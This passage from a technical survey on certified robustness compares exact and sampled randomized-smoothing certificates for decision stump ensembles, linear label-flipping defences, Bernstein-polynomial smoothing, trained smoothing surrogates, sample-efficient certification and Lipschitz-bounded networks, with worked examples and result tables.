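An exact vote could avoid the shift by assigning each word to a group by hashing the word itself, as Deep Partition Aggregation does with training examples. With ten groups, each vote would again be based on about 23 words of an average email. One inserted word would change one vote, and one replaced word would change two, since the old and new words may belong to different groups. A unanimous vote would guarantee the result against at most five insertions or two replacements, fewer than the six edits of either kind that random deletion covers at the same rate. Hashing single bytes would not work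 for programs, because there are only 256 different bytes and each group would contain the same few values repeated.

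## Gaussian noise: exact for decision stumps, still sampled for deep networks

Gaussian smoothing against ℓ2 changes, the most widely used certificate, adds independent noise to every coordinate of the input, so the number of noisy copies grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Even a table row with 20 features and ten possible noise values per feature has 10^20 noisy copies.

For ℓ1 changes, Levine and Feizi avoided this growth by letting all coordinates share one random number, but their proof measures an attack by its ℓ1 distance, the sum of the sizes of its changes. An ℓ2 certificate has to give many small changes much less weight. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level gives an ℓ1 distance of 12 but an ℓ2 distance of 0.22. The overlap between the noisy copies of two images depends only on their ℓ2 distance when the noise is independent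 and Gaussian, but not when the coordinates share their noise.

The exact ℓ1 method gives some ℓ2 protection. For images with 256 brightness levels, the smallest ℓ2 change with an ℓ1 length of 4.0 alters 1,020 values by one level each and has an ℓ2 length of 0.125. The 36.5% of CIFAR-10 images with an exact ℓ1 radius of 4.0 are therefore also safe against any change in whole brightness levels up to ℓ2 distance 0.125. Cohen and colleagues used sampling to certify 42% at 0.5, four times that distance.

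Exact certificates at larger ℓ2 distances are possible if the base classifier is simple enough for a formula to give its vote share.

### Decision stumps

A decision stump compares one feature with a threshold and returns one of two values, depending on which side of the threshold the feature falls. An ensemble averages the values of M stumps and predicts class 1 if the average is above 0.5, and class 0 otherwise. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) showed how to compute the vote share of such an ensemble under Gaussian noise without sampling.

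The stumps that use the same feature add up to a step function of that feature. The noise is independent across features, so the ensemble's total is a sum of independent random numbers, one per feature. Its distribution is easy to compute one feature at a time.

Suppose an input has two features, 1.0 and 0.75, and the Gaussian noise has σ = 0.5. An ensemble of three stumps predicts class 1 if their outputs total more than 15 points, where a point is a tenth. Two of the stumps use the first feature. One returns 2 points up to a threshold of 0.5 and 8 points above it, and the other returns 4 points up to 1.0 and 9 above it. The normal distribution gives the probability that the noisy feature falls in each range set by these thresholds.

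| First feature after noise | Probability | Points from both stumps |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 15.9% | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| between 0.5 and 1.0 | 34.1% | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| above 1.0 | 50.0% | 8 + 9 = 17 |

The third stump reads the second feature and returns 2 points up to 0.5 and 7 above it, with probabilities of 30.9% and 69.1%. Combining the two features gives the distribution of the total:

| Total points | How it arises | Probability | Class |
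|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 + 2 | 4.9% | 0 |
| 13 | 6 + 7 | 11.0% | 0 |
| 14 | 12 + 2 | 10.5% | 0 |
| 19 | 12 + 7 or 17 + 2 | 39.0% | 1 |
| 24 | 17 + 7 | 34.6% | 1 |

Class 1 has 73.6% of the votes, so the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.736), or about 0.32.

Two of the six combinations give the same total, 19, and share one entry in the table. This merging is what keeps the calculation small. With 500 features and one stump for each, there are 2^500 combinations, but if every stump returns a whole number of hundredths, the total can take only 50,001 values. Let P_i(u) be the probability that the first i features contribute a total of u. Then

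P_i(u) = Σ_j q_ij · P_{i−1}(u − g_ij),

where g_ij is the contribution of feature i on its j-th step and q_ij is the probability that the noisy feature falls on that step. The calculation starts with P_0(0) = 1, and each feature needs one pass over the list of totals. This technique, which stores partial results instead of recomputing them, is known as dynamic programming.

The method rounds the stumps' values to a grid, usually of 100 steps. The certificate is exact for the rounded ensemble, so the defender should use that one. With 100 steps, rounding moves the ensemble's average by at most 0.005. The appendix of *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* compares grids for telling handwritten 1s from 5s. The average certified radius was 2.120 with 100 steps and 2.126 with 10,000, but grids of five steps or fewer produced classifiers that gave every image the same label.

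### Training and results

Stumps trained on clean data can fail badly under noise. On a breast cancer dataset with σ = 1, an ensemble of them classified only 26.3% of test cases correctly after smoothing. Horváth and colleagues instead calculate, for every training example and threshold, the probability that noise puts the example on each side of the threshold. The stump then returns, for each side, the share of examples in class 1, with each example weighted by its probability of landing there. This raised clean accuracy to 100% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 86.1%. Training on randomly drawn noisy copies gave 75.2% at that radius, so exact calculation also helps in training.

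They also used boosting, which trains new parts of an ensemble on the examples that the existing parts handle badly. For the image tasks, they trained 20 stump ensembles this way and combined them by weighted vote. Each ensemble has its own certified radius. The combined vote is certified up to the largest radius at which ensembles with more than half the total weight are still certified. With 20 equal weights, that is the eleventh-largest radius.

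The table compares the boosted ensembles with an earlier method by Wang, Zhang et al. (2020), which bounds the worst effect an input change can have on a stump ensemble, without smoothing.

| Task and ℓ2 radius | Earlier method: certified (clean) | Exact smoothing: certified (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.7 | 60.6% (91.2%) | 82.5% (100.0%) |
| Two classes of shoes, 0.4 | 51.5% (75.5%) | 84.5% (91.0%) |
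| Handwritten 1 or 5, 0.8 | 63.4% (95.6%) | 96.3% (99.2%) |
| Handwritten 2 or 6, 0.8 | 23.0% (86.3%) | 89.6% (96.3%) |

The breast cancer figures depend on a favourable split of a small dataset. Across five splits, ensembles without boosting averaged 93.3% clean accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The image results varied by less than one point.

All of these tasks have only two classes, and they suit a model that adds up evidence from single pixels. A stump ensemble cannot use combinations of pixels, such as an edge or a texture, so it would do poorly on photographs. Full decision trees can combine features, but the exact calculation works only if no two trees use the same feature, because otherwise their outputs are not independent. That requirement rules out most tree ensembles used in practice. A deep network mixes all its inputs in the first few layers, so its score does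 not split into independent parts.

The method also works with uniform noise, for ℓ1 certificates, where the best thresholds often lie outside the range of the data. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise from −2 to 2, a black pixel falls below −1 a quarter of the time after noise, but a white pixel never does. When a stump's threshold is −1, a value below it can therefore come from the black pixel but not the white one. With noise between −8 and 8, Horváth and colleagues certified 87.4% of the 1s and 5s at ℓ1 radius 4.0, while the earlier method certified 83.8% at radius 1.0.

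### The cost of sampling, measured on the same model

Comparisons between exact and sampled voting usually also switch from a majority rule to a plurality rule. The two rules are identical when there are only two classes, so comparing the methods on a two-class stump ensemble measures the effect of estimation error alone. Horváth and colleagues certified the same ensemble for 1s and 5s with both exact and sampled voting, using σ = 0.5. The average certified radius counts misclassified images as zero.

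| Method | Average radius | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 samples | 1.102 | 92.5% | 85.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 samples | 1.403 | 92.9% | 86.9% | 75.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100,000 samples | 1.627 | 93.0% | 87.3% | 78.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.161 | 93.0% | 87.5% | 79.0% | 65.3% | 40.5% |

Up to radius 1.5, sampling with 100,000 samples per image certifies almost as many images as the exact calculation. At this noise level, that many samples cannot certify any image beyond radius 1.91. The exact method's average radius is 33% larger, almost entirely because of the images it certifies beyond that limit. It certifies 12.3% of images at radius 3.0. To certify an image at that radius, sampling would need about seven billion samples, all classified with the same label.

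Only part of this gain is useful. A classifier that always answered "1" would be right on about 55% of these images, and no attack could change its answer, so a certified accuracy of 40.5% at radius 2.5 is worse than always answering "1". The 65.3% at radius 2.0 is a real improvement.

With uniform noise, where the certified radius grows linearly with the vote share, the exact average radius was only 0.3% larger than the average from 100,000 samples. This suggests that random estimation error accounted for only a small part of the difference between exact and sampled certificates in Levine and Feizi's ℓ1 experiments.

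The exact calculation takes about 0.65 milliseconds per image. It also makes lower noise practical. At σ = 0.25, sampling with 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 0.95, but the exact calculation certified 82.8% of images at radius 1.5, more than it did at σ = 0.5.

### Rounding errors

At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy drops from 82.8% at radius 1.5 to exactly zero at 2.0. The same sudden drop appears in the other two image tasks and probably comes from rounding errors. A radius of 2.0 is 8σ, which requires a vote share above 1 − 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, and these errors can add up to more than that over thousands of additions.

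Near this limit, a rounding error could also push the share up and make the certificate too large. A simple remedy is to add up the losing class's small probability directly and round the result up, since computers store numbers near zero with much finer spacing. Single-precision arithmetic cut the time to certify all the 2s and 6s from 3 seconds to 1.2, but it reaches its limit much earlier, at about 5.3σ.

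The stump calculation never adds noise to a number, so it avoids the rounding traces that led to false certificates in Voráček and Hein's sampled examples. Their corrected procedure removes those traces.

### Features that are categories

Tables often mix numbers with categories such as occupation or marital status, to which Gaussian noise does not apply. Horváth and colleagues leave the categories unchanged, so each contributes a fixed number of points to the total. If an attacker may change r categories, the method finds the r changes that hurt the predicted class most and shifts the whole distribution of totals by their combined effect.

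Suppose the two-feature example also has a categorical feature whose current value contributes 8 points and whose other value would contribute 2. With four parts, class 1 now needs more than 20 points. It gets them with probability 95.1%, which gives a radius of 0.83. If the attacker changes the category, every total falls by 6 points, the probability drops to 73.6% and the radius drops to 0.32. The prediction is safe even if the attacker changes the category and moves the two numbers by less than 0.32.

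Horváth and colleagues tested these joint certificates on census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The data have eight categorical features and six numerical ones, with the numerical features scaled by their standard deviations. Only a quarter of the people are in the higher-income class, so the table averages the certified accuracies of the two classes.

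| Features used and categories changed | No numerical change | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ2 radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical only | 74.9% | 42.4% | 14.5% |
| Both, none changed | 77.5% | 68.1% | 48.7% |
| Both, one changed | 66.0% | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| Both, two changed | 51.4% | 37.5% | 21.5% |

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure at every radius. By that standard, the certificates are useful when the attacker changes only the numerical features, by up to 0.75 (63.3%), or changes one categorical feature and shifts the numerical ones by up to 0.5. Categorical features make the model more robust to numerical changes because they supply evidence the attacker can't alter by changing numbers.

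### Linear models and nearest neighbours

Attacks on training labels have a similar structure if the model is linear. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, flip each training label at random with probability q and consider the vote of all the classifiers that could result. They use least-squares regression, in which the prediction for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels,

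α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + α_n y_n,

with weights that do not depend on the labels. The answer is class 1 if the sum is at least 1/2. Under random flips, this is again a sum of independent parts.

Rosenfeld and colleagues do not compute its distribution. They bound the losing class's probability with the Chernoff inequality, a standard limit on how often a sum of independent numbers strays far from its mean. The certificate is therefore free of sampling error, but the vote share in it is a cautious estimate, not the exact value. If p is the winner's share, the simplest version of the certificate covers

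r = log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

changed labels, rounded down. With q = 0.1, covering 100 labels requires the losing share to be below about 10⁻¹⁵³. No amount of sampling could establish that. A tighter formula certifies about twice as many labels for the same vote share. The calculation needs special high-precision arithmetic because these probabilities are so small.

The method certified 81.3% of 600 images of dogs and fish against up to 23 changed training labels out of 1,800. Attacks that changed the same number of labels made an undefended model misclassify more than 99% of the images.

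Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the most similar training examples, also allow exact smoothing. *RAB* (Weber et al., 2020), a defence against backdoors in training data, includes an algorithm that does this without drawing many noisy training sets. For deep networks, the defence has to draw those sets and train a separate model on each one.

### Smoothing five features of an image

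The same year, two groups proposed deterministic versions of Gaussian-style smoothing for deep networks. Neither gives an exact guarantee.

In *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation*, Kao, Ko and Lu (2020) use a network to compress each image to about five features between 0 and 1, then smooth only the small classifier that reads these features. They replace each feature x_j with the share of successes in n random trials, each with success probability x_j, rather than adding Gaussian noise. Each feature then has only n + 1 possible values, so the average over all outcomes is a finite sum, known as a Bernstein polynomial. With five features, this sum has 32 terms for n = 1 and 32,768 for n = 7. The number of terms grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method cannot smooth the pixels themselves.

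The average is exact, but the certificate is not. A numerical solver starts at the image's features and searches for a point where the two leading classes are tied, and the distance to that point becomes the certified radius. This would be valid only if the solver always found the nearest tie. Suppose a feature is at 0.5 and ties occur at 0.4 and 0.9. A solver that stops at 0.9 reports a radius of 0.4, although the predicted class can change at a distance of 0.1. A certificate has to show that the true radius is at least the reported distance, but finding a tie shows only that it is at most that distance.

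The step from features back to pixels is not fully proven either. The method rescales every layer so that none can enlarge a change, but this doesn't guarantee that the features move no further than the image does. The tested network, ResNet-110, has 54 skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and each can double the size of a change. The provable bound on how much the network can enlarge a change is therefore 2^54 instead of 1. Kao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the solver's possible inaccuracy in their appendix.

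On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the method reached 87.4% clean accuracy and took 6.48 seconds per image, compared with 15 seconds for Cohen and colleagues' procedure. The reported radii stayed below those at which a standard attack succeeded, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out stronger attacks succeeding within them. Smoothing itself seems to have contributed little, since accuracy under a weaker attack was 63.6% without it and 63.2% with it.

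A valid certificate might still be possible for this classifier, because the coefficients of a Bernstein polynomial limit how fast the polynomial can change. The defender would also need a feature network with a proven bound.

### Training a network to imitate its own average

In *Adversarial Boot Camp*, Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020) tried to avoid averaging altogether. They trained a second network to match, on the clean image, the first network's average output under Gaussian noise, so a prediction takes one forward pass.

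Averaging a function over Gaussian noise has the same effect as letting heat spread for a fixed time, which smooths out differences between neighbouring points. One can approximate this process in steps, each of which finds a function that stays close to the previous one but has smaller gradients. The second network is therefore trained to match the first network's outputs, with a penalty that keeps its gradients small.

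This objective only encourages the two to be equal. Even a perfect solution would differ from the Gaussian average, because a few large steps do not reproduce continuous spreading. For example, where Gaussian averaging would reduce a fine pattern to 1.8% of its original strength, one step leaves 20% and five steps leave 5.3%. Campbell and colleagues used one step for ImageNet and five for CIFAR-10. Training adds errors too, because it controls the gradients only approximately, and only around the training images.

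Their paper gives a radius formula that needs no sampling,

R = σ√(π/2) × (highest score − second-highest score),

but this holds only for a true Gaussian average. For the main results, Campbell and colleagues ran CERTIFY on the new network, with 1,000 noisy copies per image on ImageNet and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. They skipped only the small first sample that picks the winning class. These certificates are as valid as any other sampled ones, but they apply to the vote over noisy copies of the new network, not to its answer in a single pass. The reported time of 0.011 seconds per ImageNet image, against 0.093 for a sampled prediction, is for that uncertified answer.

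An earlier version of the work, *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* (2020), used the same certification. To prepare a network for smoothing, it took up to five rounds of retraining on ImageNet, at about two days each. The later version needs only one pass through the training images, but it still requires sampling.

### Using fewer samples

For deep networks, the practical alternative is to use fewer samples. With stumps, this had little effect on certified accuracy at a moderate radius. Cutting the number of samples from 100,000 to 1,000 lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 only from 87.3% to 85.0%, although it lowered the average certified radius by 32%. Cutting the number to 10,000 lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 0.4 points and the average certified radius by 14%.

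The number of samples can also depend on the image. Certifying a radius of σ requires a vote share above 84.1%. If the first 40 copies all get the expected label, they are enough at the usual 0.1% chance of error, and the other 99,960 are not needed for this certificate. An image with a share of 85% would need many thousands of copies.

The usual confidence bound assumes a number of samples fixed in advance, so it is not valid if the defender stops as soon as the result looks good. Each additional look at the results raises the probability of a false certificate. The defender can instead plan a few checks and divide the permitted error among them. With ten checks, each may use an error of 0.01%, and the number of unanimous copies needed rises from 40 to 54. Confidence sequences are more flexible. Their bounds hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the defender can stop at any time.

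Samples drawn to certify one network can also help certify another. Companies often compress a network before using it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, and the old certificates do not apply to the compressed network. Ugare et al. reuse the original network's vote share, p_A, and estimate only how often the two networks disagree on the same noisy copies. If the networks disagree on at most a fraction ζ of copies, the compressed network's vote share is at least p_A − ζ.

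This takes fewer samples because the same number of samples bounds a proportion more tightly when it is near zero. Suppose the top class gets 90% of the original network's votes over 100,000 samples, and the compressed network agrees with the original on all 1,000 noisy copies tested. Then ζ is at most 0.7%, and the certified radius is about 1.23σ. Estimating the compressed network's share directly from 1,000 copies would give only about 1.12σ. Each of the two bounds has a 0.1% chance of error, so the total chance of a false certificate rises to 0.2%.

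### Networks with a built-in bound

Smoothing produces a classifier whose scores cannot change quickly. One can also build this limit into the network and skip the noise altogether. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and its scores, taken together, never move further than the input does in ℓ2 distance. The gap between two scores then changes by at most √2 times that distance, which gives the certificate

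R = (highest score − second-highest score) / √2.

A gap of 0.71 certifies a radius of 0.5. One forward pass gives both the prediction and the radius, with no sampling error. The certificate applies to the network itself instead of a smoothed version of it.

For an ordinary layer, the bound requires dividing the weights by the most they can stretch an input. Skip connections need a different treatment, such as averaging a layer's input and output instead of adding them, which keeps the constant at 1. Kao and colleagues rescaled the ordinary layers this way, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 93.5%, but the loss may have been so small because they left the skip connections unrestricted.

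The constraint has to hold in every layer throughout training, so unlike randomized smoothing, this method cannot certify an existing network. LipNeXt, published in January 2026, is a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound.
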